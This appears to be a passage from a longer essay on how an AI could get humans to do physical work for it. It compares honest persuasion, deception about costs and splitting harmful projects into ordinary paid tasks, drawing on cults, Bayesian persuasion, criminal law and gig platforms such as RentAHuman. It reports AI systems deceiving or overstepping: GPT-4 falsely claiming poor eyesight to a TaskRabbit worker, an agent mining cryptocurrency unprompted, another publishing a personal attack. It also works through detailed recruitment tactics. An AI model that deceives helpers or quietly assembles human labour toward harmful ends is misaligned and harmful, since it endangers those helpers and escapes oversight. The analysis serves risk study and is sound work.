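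Taguchi Shūji had taken part in the cover-up, but he lost faith in Asahara and decided to leave and tell the public. In February 1989, Asahara ordered other members to kill him. He justified this with *poa*, originally the idea that a spiritually advanced person could help the dead to a better rebirth. Asahara extended it to killing, and claimed that the murder had saved Taguchi from the sin of undermining the truth. That November, members also killed a lawyer who was investigating the group, along with his wife and infant son.

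One of the people Asahara chose for the lawyer's murder was Nakagawa Tomomasa, a qualified doctor, who agreed knowing that he was going to kill someone. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, Nakagawa felt elated and took the order as proof that he had risen above ordinary morality and that Asahara had recognised it.

This case is consistent with Caplan's claim about ten words, but it contradicts the claim that no amount of talking can get a person to accept such a thing. Asahara's teaching evidently mattered a great deal, because without *poa* Nakagawa would have had no reason to think of the murder as a "salvation mission". But Nakagawa belonged to a community that had cut itself off from the outside world, and he heard the doctrine from a man he had promised to obey. An explanation of *poa* would not have persuaded a doctor in an ordinary Tokyo hospital.

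Asahara's followers described him as charismatic, but he and the group's other leaders used force as well as doctrine to keep some of them. Danzig and colleagues found that the leaders persuaded, isolated or killed dissenters. Members who tried to leave risked being kidnapped, because the group believed it was saving them from hell.

He could not attract the public either. Aum ran candidates for parliament in February 1990, and all of them lost badly, with much mockery from the press. The World Religions and Spirituality Project attributes Aum's trouble in recruiting partly to its demands for hardship, a break with family and total obedience, which appealed to a small, zealous minority but put off most young Japanese.

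### War, cults and gradual commitment

People do go to war, join cults and die for causes, and anyone who thinks people resist persuasion has to explain this. Britain fought the first year and a half of the First World War without conscription, and more than two million men volunteered. Speeches, posters and newspapers clearly helped persuade a great many people to put themselves in danger.

But the army also paid these men, and many of them enlisted alongside friends and neighbours who would have noticed if they had stayed behind. Many also expected a short war, so they greatly underestimated what they were risking. By 1916 everyone had seen the casualty lists, and Parliament introduced conscription because too few men were volunteering. From then on, a man could be sent to prison for refusing to go, so his going is very little evidence that anyone had persuaded him.

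In the 80,000 Hours interview, Caplan argued that it is much easier to get people to risk their lives where life has little value, and that people with good lives become cowardly. He attributed the world wars to countries acquiring modern technology a generation or so before their newly rich populations lost the old willingness to die. If he is right, people's resistance to persuasion depends less on how good the words are than on how much they have to lose. People with comfortable lives would then be harder to persuade, but an AI could look for helpers among people who have much less.

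Cults work more slowly, often through gradual commitment, in which a person agrees to a series of demands, each only a little greater than the last, and ends up doing something they would have refused at the start. A new member of Asahara's group agreed to a yoga class. Later, he might agree to a fast, then to living in a commune, and then to keeping quiet about a death. He compared each new demand with what he was already doing, not with his life before he joined.

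Leaving also became harder. A member who had left his job and broken with his family had less to go back to. One who had helped hide a death couldn't report it without confessing to a crime. By then, even someone who had stopped believing could find the next demand less frightening than leaving.

Gradual commitment also works by letting unsuitable people leave. One former member said that a third of Asahara's disciples dropped out when the yoga school became a religion in 1987. If a movement made ten demands in turn and lost a third of its remaining members at each, it would keep about 17 out of every 1,000. An outsider who saw only those 17 might think the leader could persuade anyone to do anything.

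Some of the steps can also involve deception. Japan's Ministry of Justice describes how followers of one of Aum's successor groups build relationships with people in yoga classes and lower their reservations about the group before naming it and inviting them to join. Someone recruited this way didn't agree to join the group when they took up yoga. They may still decide freely once they hear the name, but by then refusing means disappointing people they have come to like.

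Elsewhere in the interview, while discussing biological weapons, Caplan said that making most things requires several inputs, and that having more of one can't fully make up for lacking another. If you halve the materials for a car, it won't run however many workers you hire. The same point applies to recruitment. A soldier or a cult member willing to kill is the product of several things, including words, time, companions and often pay or force. Better words would help, but there is no good reason to think they could replace all the rest.

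An AI could supply some of the other inputs. It could pay people, introduce recruits to one another and, if it had the time, work on each of them for years. Asahara took about five years to get from his first yoga classes to his first murder. Force would be harder to supply, and Aum needed it when Taguchi decided to talk. An AI that had not yet found anyone willing to use violence would have had to change Taguchi's mind or let him go.

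## How deceiving people about costs differs from persuading them to bear them

Nakagawa Tomomasa, the doctor who helped Aum Shinrikyo murder a lawyer, knew he was going to kill someone, so he needed a doctrine that made killing holy. If Asahara, the group's leader, had instead given him a sealed box with something deadly inside to leave on the lawyer's doorstep, Nakagawa would only have needed to believe it was an ordinary box.

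### What the helper weighs

A simple rule covers both requests. People agree to do something if the benefit they see in it, plus any pay, is at least the cost they expect:

benefit + pay ≥ perceived cost

The benefit can be anything the person cares about, such as a good cause, a friend's gratitude or a better rebirth. The rule doesn't include the true cost, because that cost can affect a decision only if the person knows about it.

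Someone who wants help and is honest about the cost has to give people more reason to bear it. Honest persuasion can also lower the cost a person expects if they have overestimated the danger, but only as far as the true cost. Deception can lower the expected cost to almost nothing without changing the true cost.

Suppose an AI offers a courier $100 to take a parcel across town. The trip will take an hour, which he values at $20. There is also a 10% chance that the police will arrest him for what is inside, and he would pay $400,000 to avoid the trial and prison sentence. The true cost of the job is therefore $20 plus a tenth of $400,000, or $40,020.

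A courier who knew the true cost of delivering the parcel would expect to lose $39,920. The AI would have to pay him that much more or convince him that the delivery did that much good. A courier who thinks the parcel contains books expects a cost of only $20 and expects to come out $80 ahead, so the AI doesn't need to offer him anything more.

If the loss were $800,000, the informed courier would be $79,920 short and the deceived one would still be $80 ahead. Some people would never knowingly carry the parcel, for any money or any cause, but would carry it like anyone else if they believed it was a box of books. Persuasion gets harder as the true cost rises, whereas deception gets harder as the cost becomes easier to notice.

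A strictly logical courier would refuse on very slight suspicion. He is only $80 ahead, so if an arrest would cost him $400,000, he should refuse once he puts the chance of it above 1 in 5,000. If it would cost him $800,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000, so high stakes can also make deception harder if the helper has any suspicion at all. Offering more money may not solve this. In the $400,000 case, a $5,000 fee would let him tolerate a chance of just over 1%, but $5,000 for an hour's work is a good reason to suspect that the chance is higher.

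Few real couriers think like this. Most treat a 1 in 5,000 chance as no chance, because otherwise they could never carry anything for strangers. In practice, their decision depends on whether something draws their attention to the danger, such as a smell, a strange instruction or a warning from another courier.

The hidden cost may also be to the helper's conscience. Someone who rents a van for a stranger may be in no legal danger and still be horrified to learn that it carried a bomb.

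### How far selective honesty can go

An AI could also tell only truths, but choose carefully which ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out the most that a speaker can gain this way. They assumed a difficult listener, who knows that the speaker is choosing the evidence to suit himself and who revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a probability.

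Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

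If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, such an investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that only half of those implicated are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict them. The prosecutor never lies to her, yet she convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

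This works because the judge becomes certain that the other 40 defendants are innocent. The prosecutor loses no convictions as a result, since the judge would have acquitted them anyway. Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's estimates of the probability of guilt average 30%, which is where she started. They do, because her estimate is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the rest.

The same calculation applies to recruitment. Suppose a helper thinks a job is 30% likely to be harmless and will take it if he becomes at least 50% confident that it is. An honest but selective AI does best if its evidence reassures him about every harmless job and three in seven of the harmful ones. He then accepts all the harmless jobs and about 43% of the harmful ones.

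By the earlier rule for acting on a claim, a helper who could lose nine times as much as he could gain should need 90% confidence before he agrees. The AI can then get him to accept only about 5% of harmful jobs. In general, if he starts with confidence *p* and needs confidence *t*, the largest share of harmful jobs he will accept is *p*(1 − *t*) divided by *t*(1 − *p*). If he starts at or above *t*, he accepts every job.

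| How likely he thinks it is, at the start, that a job is harmless | Harmful jobs accepted if he needs 50% confidence | If he needs 90% | If he needs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 100% | 26% | 2% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 19% |

A liar whom he fully believes gets him to accept every harmful job, whatever the stakes.

Selective honesty is therefore weak against someone who is suspicious and has a lot to lose, but much stronger against someone who starts out trusting. If 19 in 20 of the jobs a person sees are harmless, he may accept a harmful one without hearing any argument for it, because he correctly believes that any given job is probably harmless.

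These limits assume that the speaker is committed to a rule for what he will reveal, and that the listener knows the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable for a courtroom, because the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose important evidence in the defendant's favour. They also mention medical researchers, who must register a trial before enrolling anyone. Kamenica (2019) points out that the results would be the same if the speaker publicly chose how much to find out, then revealed as much of it as he liked in verifiable messages. But nobody holds an AI recruiter to a disclosure rule, and a courier who has promised not to open a parcel can verify very little about it.

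An AI gains nothing by dropping the commitment if the helper still updates correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication would gain it more, so even by lying it could not get such a helper to accept more than 43% of harmful jobs, and it would often do much worse. If it calls every job harmless, its assurances carry no information, and a helper who knows this should refuse every time.

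*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers speakers who only sometimes have to follow their announced rule. In its example, a central bank's report may follow the official method or contain whatever the country's leader wants, and a firm reading it can't tell which. In the helper's case, an AI that was free to lie one time in five could still get the helper to agree the full 43% of the time by following a stricter rule when it wasn't free to lie. If it could lie more than 43% of the time, a helper who knew this would refuse every request.

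A speaker who chooses which truths to tell also has to judge correctly how much convincing the listener needs. Robertson changed the prosecutor example so that the judge considers it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. The prosecutor still gains even if the judge feels this very strongly, as long as he doesn't underestimate how strongly. An AI that aimed to make a helper 50% confident would gain nothing if the helper needed to be 60% confident to act.

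A liar can therefore win every harmful case only if the helper is mistaken about the speaker as well as the parcel. Such helpers are probably common, because people rarely know what rule a speaker is following. In a LessWrong discussion, also called *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist suggested using the model to study how people could learn from a persuasive AI. Someone replied that the hard part would be getting the AI to tell the truth, which the model assumes it does. The same problem applies to recruitment, because an AI willing to lie has no reason to keep within the limits on honest speakers.

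### What deception loses

A deceived helper is easier to recruit than a persuaded one but usually less useful.

Deception is better suited to a single errand than to a year's work, because a courier who was deceived about the risk of prison will probably stop when he finds out. A courier who knew the risk and agreed anyway can still change her mind, but nothing was hidden from her that she could later discover. If each delivery gives the deceived courier a 5% chance of noticing something wrong, he has about a 60% chance of completing ten deliveries without noticing and only an 8% chance of completing fifty.

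He also can't improvise. A man who thinks he is carrying books has no reason to avoid a police car outside the address and may ask the officer for directions, whereas an accomplice would drive past and come back later. The AI could guide him by phone, but every instruction would have to make sense for a box of books, and any that didn't would be a clue that the box held something else.

A deceived helper may even work against the deceiver's aim without knowing it. Suppose an AI tells an engineer that an unusual valve setting is part of a safety test. When the pressure rises too far, she will put the valve back, because she is trying to keep the plant safe. An accomplice would know that the pressure was meant to rise. The more a task depends on the helper's own judgement, the more the helper needs to understand its purpose.

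Secrecy is difficult too. A courier who thinks he has nothing to hide gives his real name, keeps the receipt and tells his wife about the job. If the AI asks him not to do these things, he will wonder why.

Once a deceived person learns the truth, he has good reasons to report it. He is angry, and unlike the Aum members who had helped to hide a death, he can go to the police without confessing to anything he did knowingly.

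Deception also has advantages after recruitment. A courier who thinks he is carrying books won't look nervous at a checkpoint, and he can't give away a plan he doesn't know. For a short, simple task, these advantages may outweigh the weaknesses.

### Consent and informed acceptance

Informed acceptance is agreement that the person would still give if they knew the true cost. If someone told the courier about the 10% risk and asked him again, he would almost certainly refuse, so his agreement to carry a box of books was not informed acceptance of the real job.

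A devoted supporter of the AI might pass the same test. If the AI lied to her that the parcel was safe, but she would have carried it even knowing the danger, the lie didn't change what she did. The lie may still have wronged her, because the AI gave her no chance to decide for herself.

Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation makes a patient's consent invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The entry lists ten everyday tactics that people would call manipulation, including understating the disadvantages of what the manipulator wants. Philosophers disagree about what forms of manipulation have in common. Some think manipulation means tricking people into false beliefs, unsuitable emotions or bad reasons. Others point out that nagging and emotional blackmail involve no trick, and describe at least some manipulation as pressure.

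Deceiving people about a risk can wrong them even if they come to no harm. Nine out of ten deceived couriers come home safely with $100, but each of them could still complain that the AI risked his freedom without asking him. A common explanation is that manipulation interferes with people's autonomy, their ability to run their lives by their own reasons. Few philosophers, if any, argue that it is wrong only when it hurts the person manipulated.

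That explanation has difficulties too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend has arguably protected her autonomy, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. On the usual view, there is a presumption against manipulation that other considerations can outweigh. For example, an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is has probably done the right thing.

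Being open about the cost doesn't make a request fair either. A chatbot companion could sulk, nag or threaten to end the relationship until a lonely user agreed to something she knew could send her to prison. According to a theory by the philosopher Robert Noggle, pressure like this works through weakness of will, because its target gives in against her better judgement. By the definitions used here, this still counts as persuasion and informed acceptance, since she knows what she is risking. Informed acceptance shows that nobody hid the cost, but she may still not have decided freely.

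El-Sayed and colleagues quote a proposed European Union ban on manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban would apply only if the technique led the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision caused or was likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. It seems to cover an AI that hid the danger of the parcel, but it might not cover one that openly told a supporter she would probably go to prison, however much harm followed.

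### Who is guilty

An innocent agent is someone whom another person uses to commit a crime and who lacks the knowledge or capacity to be guilty of it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* illustrates this with the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was the murderer because only he knew the apple was poisoned.

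Many American states have based their criminal law partly on the Model Penal Code, a set of draft laws written by legal scholars. Section 2.06 covers innocent agents, and Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Liability for conduct of another* follows it closely. A person is accountable for someone else's conduct if, with the state of mind that the offence requires, "he causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". The Marshall Islands has almost the same rule in *Liability for Conduct of Another; Complicity*. A legal treatise, in *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, calls the helper an "innocent instrumentality". The court combines the deceiver's state of mind with the helper's act. If the deceiver had honestly persuaded the helper to join in, both would normally be guilty.

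Whether the helper is innocent depends on what he believed. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means he lacked the state of mind the offence requires. If the offence requires knowledge of a fact, he counts as knowing it if he was aware of a high probability that it was true, unless he actually believed it was false. A courier who strongly suspects that a box contains drugs may therefore count as knowing it, even if he avoids asking. Other offences require only recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and some minor ones require no guilty state of mind.

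Lawyers also distinguish fraud about the nature of an act from fraud about the reasons for it. If a man signs what he thinks is a delivery receipt, but it is really a promise to pay someone else's debts, courts have traditionally treated him as not having agreed to the promise. A man who buys a car because the seller lied about why it was cheap has agreed to buy it, although he may be able to cancel the sale. Similarly, a courier who thinks his parcel of heroin is a box of books doesn't know what he is doing, but one who knows it is heroin and wrongly believes the profits will pay for a child's operation will probably be guilty.

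This distinction differs slightly from the one between lying about costs and lying about benefits. An AI might tell the courier truthfully that he is carrying heroin but falsely that the police never search that road. He would be badly wrong about the cost, but he would still be knowingly smuggling drugs.

The AI could also admit to a smaller crime. It might tell the courier that the box contains untaxed cigarettes when it contains a bomb. Under the Model Penal Code, he could then be convicted only at the level of the offence he thought he was committing. This lie avoids some of the weaknesses of deception, because the courier already expects secrecy and strange instructions, and he can't go to the police without admitting to smuggling. But the AI has to persuade him to risk a fine, which it wouldn't have to do if he thought he was carrying books.

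The innocent-agent rule relies on there being a guilty person behind the innocent one. If a human uses an AI to deceive a courier, that human is the obvious person to prosecute. If a user asked the AI only to make some money and the AI thought of the scheme itself, there may be nobody to prosecute. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that the user didn't intend the crime, the developer didn't foresee it, and the AI is not a legal person and so can't have a guilty mind.

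According to the official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, a person who recklessly or negligently causes an innocent person to act can be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness or negligence. A prosecutor might therefore be able to charge a user who gave an AI a bank card and ignored clear signs of what it was doing, but not with a crime that requires intent.

### Omissions, half-truths and honest mistakes

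Many requests combine persuasion and deception, or mislead the helper without a lie. The parcel job could go wrong in several ways.

| What the AI tells the courier | Cost he expects | Extra benefit he needs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole truth | $40,020 | $39,920 |
| Nothing about the risk | $20 | None |
| That the risk is 1%, when it is 10% | $4,020 | $3,920 |
| The true risk, with a false story about the good he will do | $40,020 | $39,920, which the story has to supply |
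| That the parcel is safe, because the AI has made a mistake | $20 | None |

An AI that says nothing about the risk is not lying under the most widely accepted definition, because it makes no statement about the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) breaks that definition into four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone, and intends that person to believe it. Some philosophers reject this definition and count withholding information in order to deceive as lying. Whether the omission counts as a lie makes no difference to the courier's decision, because he still expects a cost of $20.

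Omission works only while the courier doesn't think to ask about the risk. He could also treat the AI's silence as a bad sign if he knew it could easily prove a parcel was safe. Once he asks whether anyone has been arrested, the AI has to admit the danger, lie, or mislead him with something true. For example, "Nobody has ever been arrested carrying one of these" would be true if he were the first courier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of statement a palter. By the traditional definition it isn't a lie either, but it is still deception about costs if the AI says it to hide the risk.

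An AI that understates a risk still has some persuading to do. If it admits to a 1% chance of arrest when the real chance is 10%, the courier is $3,920 short, and the AI has to make up the difference with money or reasons. The lie hides the other $36,000 from him. His acceptance of a 1% risk doesn't count as informed acceptance of a 10% risk unless he would have taken that too.

Invented benefits are the most awkward case. Suppose the AI admits the full risk but falsely says that the parcel contains medicine for a dying child, and the courier values saving the child at $40,000. With his $100, he now believes he is $80 ahead. He knowingly accepted the true cost, so he has given informed acceptance as defined here, even though the AI has badly deceived him. Informed acceptance is therefore weaker than full informed consent, which would also require him to understand the benefits.

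Like honest persuasion, the false story must give the courier $39,920 worth of reasons to take the risk. Inventing such reasons is easier than finding true ones, but he still has to want the supposed benefit enough to risk prison for it. Asahara's followers may have been in a similar position if the salvation he promised them was false. A false promise of pay works the same way, except that the courier will notice when the money doesn't come.

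The AI could also be mistaken, either because it has a false customs record or because it hallucinates, producing a plausible statement with no basis in fact. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define deception broadly enough to include such mistakes, because it is often hard to tell whether a model intends anything. They use "strategic deception" for the narrower case of a system that can give true answers but selectively gives false ones when rewards or instructions favour them.

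Even a well-reasoned argument can lead someone into danger if it leaves out a fact that nobody in the conversation knows. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of persuading someone to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. An honest AI might similarly cause the courier's arrest because it didn't know a relevant fact, and his perceived cost would be just as wrong as if it had lied.

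Over many jobs, it should become possible to tell deception from honest mistakes. An AI that makes honest mistakes will sometimes call a dangerous parcel safe and sometimes call a harmless one dangerous, and it should correct itself when shown the correct record. If it is deceiving couriers to get parcels delivered, nearly all its errors will make the jobs look safer than they are. This test requires records of many jobs and a reliable way to find out what was in the parcels, and an individual courier is unlikely to have either.

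## The view that an AI would hire or mislead helpers instead of winning them over

On the third view, an AI would get nearly all its physical work done by people who do not know what the work is for. It would divide a harmful project into jobs that each look ordinary and pay the usual rate for each. A courier who thinks he is carrying books would not need to believe in a cause or be paid unusually well. People weigh pay and other benefits against the downsides they expect, so $25 can be enough for an hour's errand even if the errand contributes to something harmful.

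This view is consistent with most of what sceptics say about persuasion. The militants Kurzman studied asked openly for martyrs and found few, but almost anyone can find somebody to deliver a parcel. If persuasion rarely gets people to make great sacrifices knowingly, an AI has a good reason not to ask for such sacrifices.

### One ordinary job each

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* compares an AI agent to the planner in a heist film, who may be the only character who knows the whole plan. The agent breaks its goal into small tasks and hires a person, or "tasker", for each one. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent decides on an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people online to register a company, set up its finances and organise meetings. These are normal jobs for the taskers. The scheme is running within weeks, and the user, who never wanted one, is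 horrified.

An agent can pay taskers to use their senses and a little judgement on the spot, as well as to do physical work. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent asks a courier whether some food smells bad before he delivers it. In a version with several agents, each hires its own people, and nobody in one branch knows about the others, as in a terrorist group organised into cells.

Dividing the work hides its purpose only if no single job reveals it. A pyramid scheme is mostly paperwork and meetings, so it is easy to divide this way. A violent crime usually includes an act that hurts somebody, and whoever does it will know that it does, unless the AI can disguise that act too.

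The Manhattan Project is probably the largest example of people working on something without knowing what it was. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, tens of thousands of people worked in plants that enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb, and most of them learned what it was for from the news about Hiroshima. Many of the operators were young women with no scientific training, who spent their shifts adjusting dials to keep a needle in the right place. The project had advantages a rogue AI would lack, since a wartime government could demand silence and the workers reasonably assumed they were helping to win the war. The physicists and engineers who designed the plants also had to know what they were designing, but an AI that could do the design itself might need to hire only the operators.

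### Whether nobody would be responsible

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* supports its claim that nobody may be responsible for such a crime with five scenarios. For each, it considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the tasker would be liable, which gives 20 outcomes. Somebody is clearly liable in only one, where a user deliberately orders a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine the party isn't liable.

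This tally exaggerates the gap because it counts parties instead of crimes. No court can convict the AI in any scenario, so the AI accounts for five of the nine. If a user orders a bank robbery and goes to prison for it, it hardly matters that the developer goes free. The law has a gap only when all four parties escape conviction, as they might in the pyramid scheme if the taskers were innocent agents.

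Some taskers will have known more than they admit, and courts in several countries won't acquit someone who deliberately avoided finding out. Singapore, which can hang people for carrying drugs, has decided many such cases. *The Doctrine of Wilful Blindness in Drug Offences* explains that the law treats a courier as if he had known about the drugs if he had a suspicion "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts" and deliberately decided not to ask. *Nagaenthran a/l K Dharmalingam v PP* adds that wilful blindness differs from negligence because it depends on what the courier himself knew, not on what a more careful person would have guessed. openparliament.ca (2022) records a similar explanation to a Canadian parliamentary committee, about someone who suspects that goods he has been offered are illegal and chooses not to find out.

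Under the doctrine, a court could therefore convict a tasker who noticed wires in a supposed box of books and decided not to ask, but not one who noticed nothing. Recklessness is easier to prove, but it still requires that he was aware of some risk. Both rules are less likely to apply when an AI disguises the job well.

Users have a weaker excuse, since recklessness is enough for some offences. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that negligence will cover more users as the dangers of agents become common knowledge, and some of its examples help to spread that knowledge. An Alibaba agent started mining cryptocurrency unprompted during its training, and another agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Someone who has read about cases like these can't easily claim that an agent breaking the rules was unforeseeable.

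The claim is strongest for developers. According to Just Security, criminal law usually requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully, which arguably protects AI companies because their systems are unpredictable. Charging them with helping someone else's crime is also difficult, because their products have so many lawful uses.

So there is a gap, but it is narrower than the figure of nine in twenty implies. It is limited to crimes in which the user was reasonably careful, the taskers suspected nothing and the developer broke no rule. Arguably none of them deserves punishment, though the victims have still lost their money.

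To help close the gap, the paper proposes strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, for users and taskers who ignore commonly known risks. It compares a user who releases an agent to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who can be liable under Britain's Animals Act 1971 for harm the animal does, even without being at fault. Strict liability is fairer to users than to taskers, because the user chose the agent and can usually switch it off, while a courier who honestly believed he was carrying books could do little except refuse all such work.

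Legal responsibility also affects only indirectly whether an AI could get help, because the AI itself can't be imprisoned. The law can hinder it by giving users a reason to supervise their agents and taskers a reason to ask questions, though it only affects taskers who know the law.

### What people post on RentAHuman

A website launched on 1 February 2026 provides some evidence of what happens when software can hire strangers. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that people list their skills and hourly rates on the site and AI agents can hire them. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an early listing that offered $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and concludes that the whole platform is probably a gimmick.

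Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, analysed the 303 public listings they found there on 20 February. Requesters had posted 204 through the ordinary website and 99, about a third, through interfaces meant for software. The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings that offered around a million dollars each.

Two people independently judged whether each listing was relevant to security. They disagreed on 24 listings and settled those by discussion. Their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then sorted the suspicious listings into six kinds of abuse.

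| Kind of abuse | Listings | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information about places and people | 12 | $10 |
| Creating accounts for someone else to use | 8 | $13 |
| Inflating social media followings | 5 | $1 |
| Signing up through referral links | 5 | $4 |
| Impersonating someone at work or in job interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Helping to get past a login check | 1 | $60 |

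Some of these are plainly dishonest. A person who sits a job interview under somebody else's name knows that he is deceiving the employer. Others look harmless, such as the seven of the twelve information-gathering listings that asked workers to phone an organisation and report back. The paper's example is a call to a public institution to confirm its opening hours. The coders also counted a listing for someone to bring a cold drink to a man at a club in Barcelona. Mehta and Deshkumar present this as an agent acting in the physical world with no apparent human review, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes the agent's listing as saying that the drink is for "my human David", which suggests that the agent was working for him.

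The phone calls illustrate the third view well. Asking when a building opens is an ordinary $10 job, and the caller could not tell whether the client wanted the answer for a bad reason.

A programmatic listing also isn't necessarily the work of an autonomous AI, because a person can write a script that posts listings or tell an agent exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the median gap between programmatic listings was four minutes, compared with about 34 minutes for listings posted through the website. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. These short gaps are good evidence that software posted the listings, but they don't show that software decided what to ask for. Workers could not tell either, because the platform labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including all of the 99.

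It is also doubtful that anyone did much work. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4%, were filled or partly filled. That can't be right, because their own breakdown has 168 listings still open and 50 cancelled. The 295 appears to be the number of filled places. One listing can offer hundreds of places, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 in total, so requesters had filled about 2.4%. Another table in the paper lists the share as 0.8%. Nine listings, mostly social media campaigns, account for 194 of the 295 filled places, and 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" show none.

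Some people may have worked without appearing in these figures. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. A reporter also "didn't make a single cent", according to the full title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). A requester can evidently get small favours this way without paying, but people are unlikely to keep working for such a requester.

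The researchers also wrote seven simple screening rules, which looked for things like requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another app. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers counted only one as a false positive. This probably overstates how well the rules would work, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same listings and didn't count obvious spam as a false positive. Their six kinds of abuse also add up to only 35 listings, fewer than the 51 they counted as correctly flagged. If 35 is the right total, at least 17 of the 52, or about a third, were false alarms.

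Later data has the same gap. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 404. Only 72 carried a label linking the requester to an agent or bot, and these came from 20 displayed names. Three quarters of the 72 required the worker to do something in the physical world, compared with 45% of those with a human label. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis to test, partly because so many of the 72 were for research fieldwork. The labels don't prove that an AI was acting on its own, and the study has no data on completed work.

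Many people have offered to work through the platform. In its first days, Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported more than 160,000 sign-ups and 81 agents posting jobs. By July there were more than 776,000 sign-ups by the platform's own count, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), or roughly a thousand for every task listing in YeckehZaare's sample. RentAHuman's website advertises its number of profiles but not how many tasks have been completed. The company says in its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that its live projects include an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics companies.

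### Shops with an AI manager

The company Andon Labs has gone further and let AI agents manage staff. According to Fortune (2026), the agent in charge of its café advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without human help. At the company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers.

Luna kept its camera off during interviews. When an applicant asked why, it answered, "I'm an AI. I have no face", according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which cites an NBC report. But The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna didn't always disclose that it was an AI, and that it offered some applicants a job after one call of five to fifteen minutes.

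These people took normal jobs in a real shop, and Luna did not need to persuade them of anything unusual. But their contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and legal protection. When Luna fired someone, humans had to remind it of its own rules and reviewed the decision. The experiment shows that an AI can recruit staff when a human company backs it, but not whether people would accept a long-term job from an AI without one. The Next Web adds that the shop has not made a profit, which was the only thing Luna was instructed to do.

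### What earlier helpers believed

In March 2023, when it released GPT-4, OpenAI described the best-known case of an AI misleading a hired helper. Testers from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve one of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

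A researcher had pointed the model to TaskRabbit and operated the browser for it, so it acted less independently than it might seem. The worker was wrong only about who the client was. He knew what he was doing and that it would take about a minute.

Human plotters have misled helpers about far more. On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport and put a nerve agent on his face. He died soon afterwards. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show. The men who hired them had already paid them to play similar, harmless pranks on other people.

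The police said the women must have known the liquid was poisonous because they hurried off to wash their hands, but people might do the same after touching anything sticky. In 2018 a judge ruled that there was enough evidence for the murder trial to continue. The next year, prosecutors dropped the charge against Siti Aisyah. Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and soon went home, so no court ever decided what the women had believed.

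They spent about two years in prison facing a possible death sentence for something that, if their account is true, they expected at worst to anger a stranger. Several North Korean suspects left Malaysia the same day. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts something similar for taskers whose client can't be traced, because the police will have a strong incentive to pursue the only people they can identify. Even a tasker who is legally an innocent agent can suffer severely before a court recognizes it.

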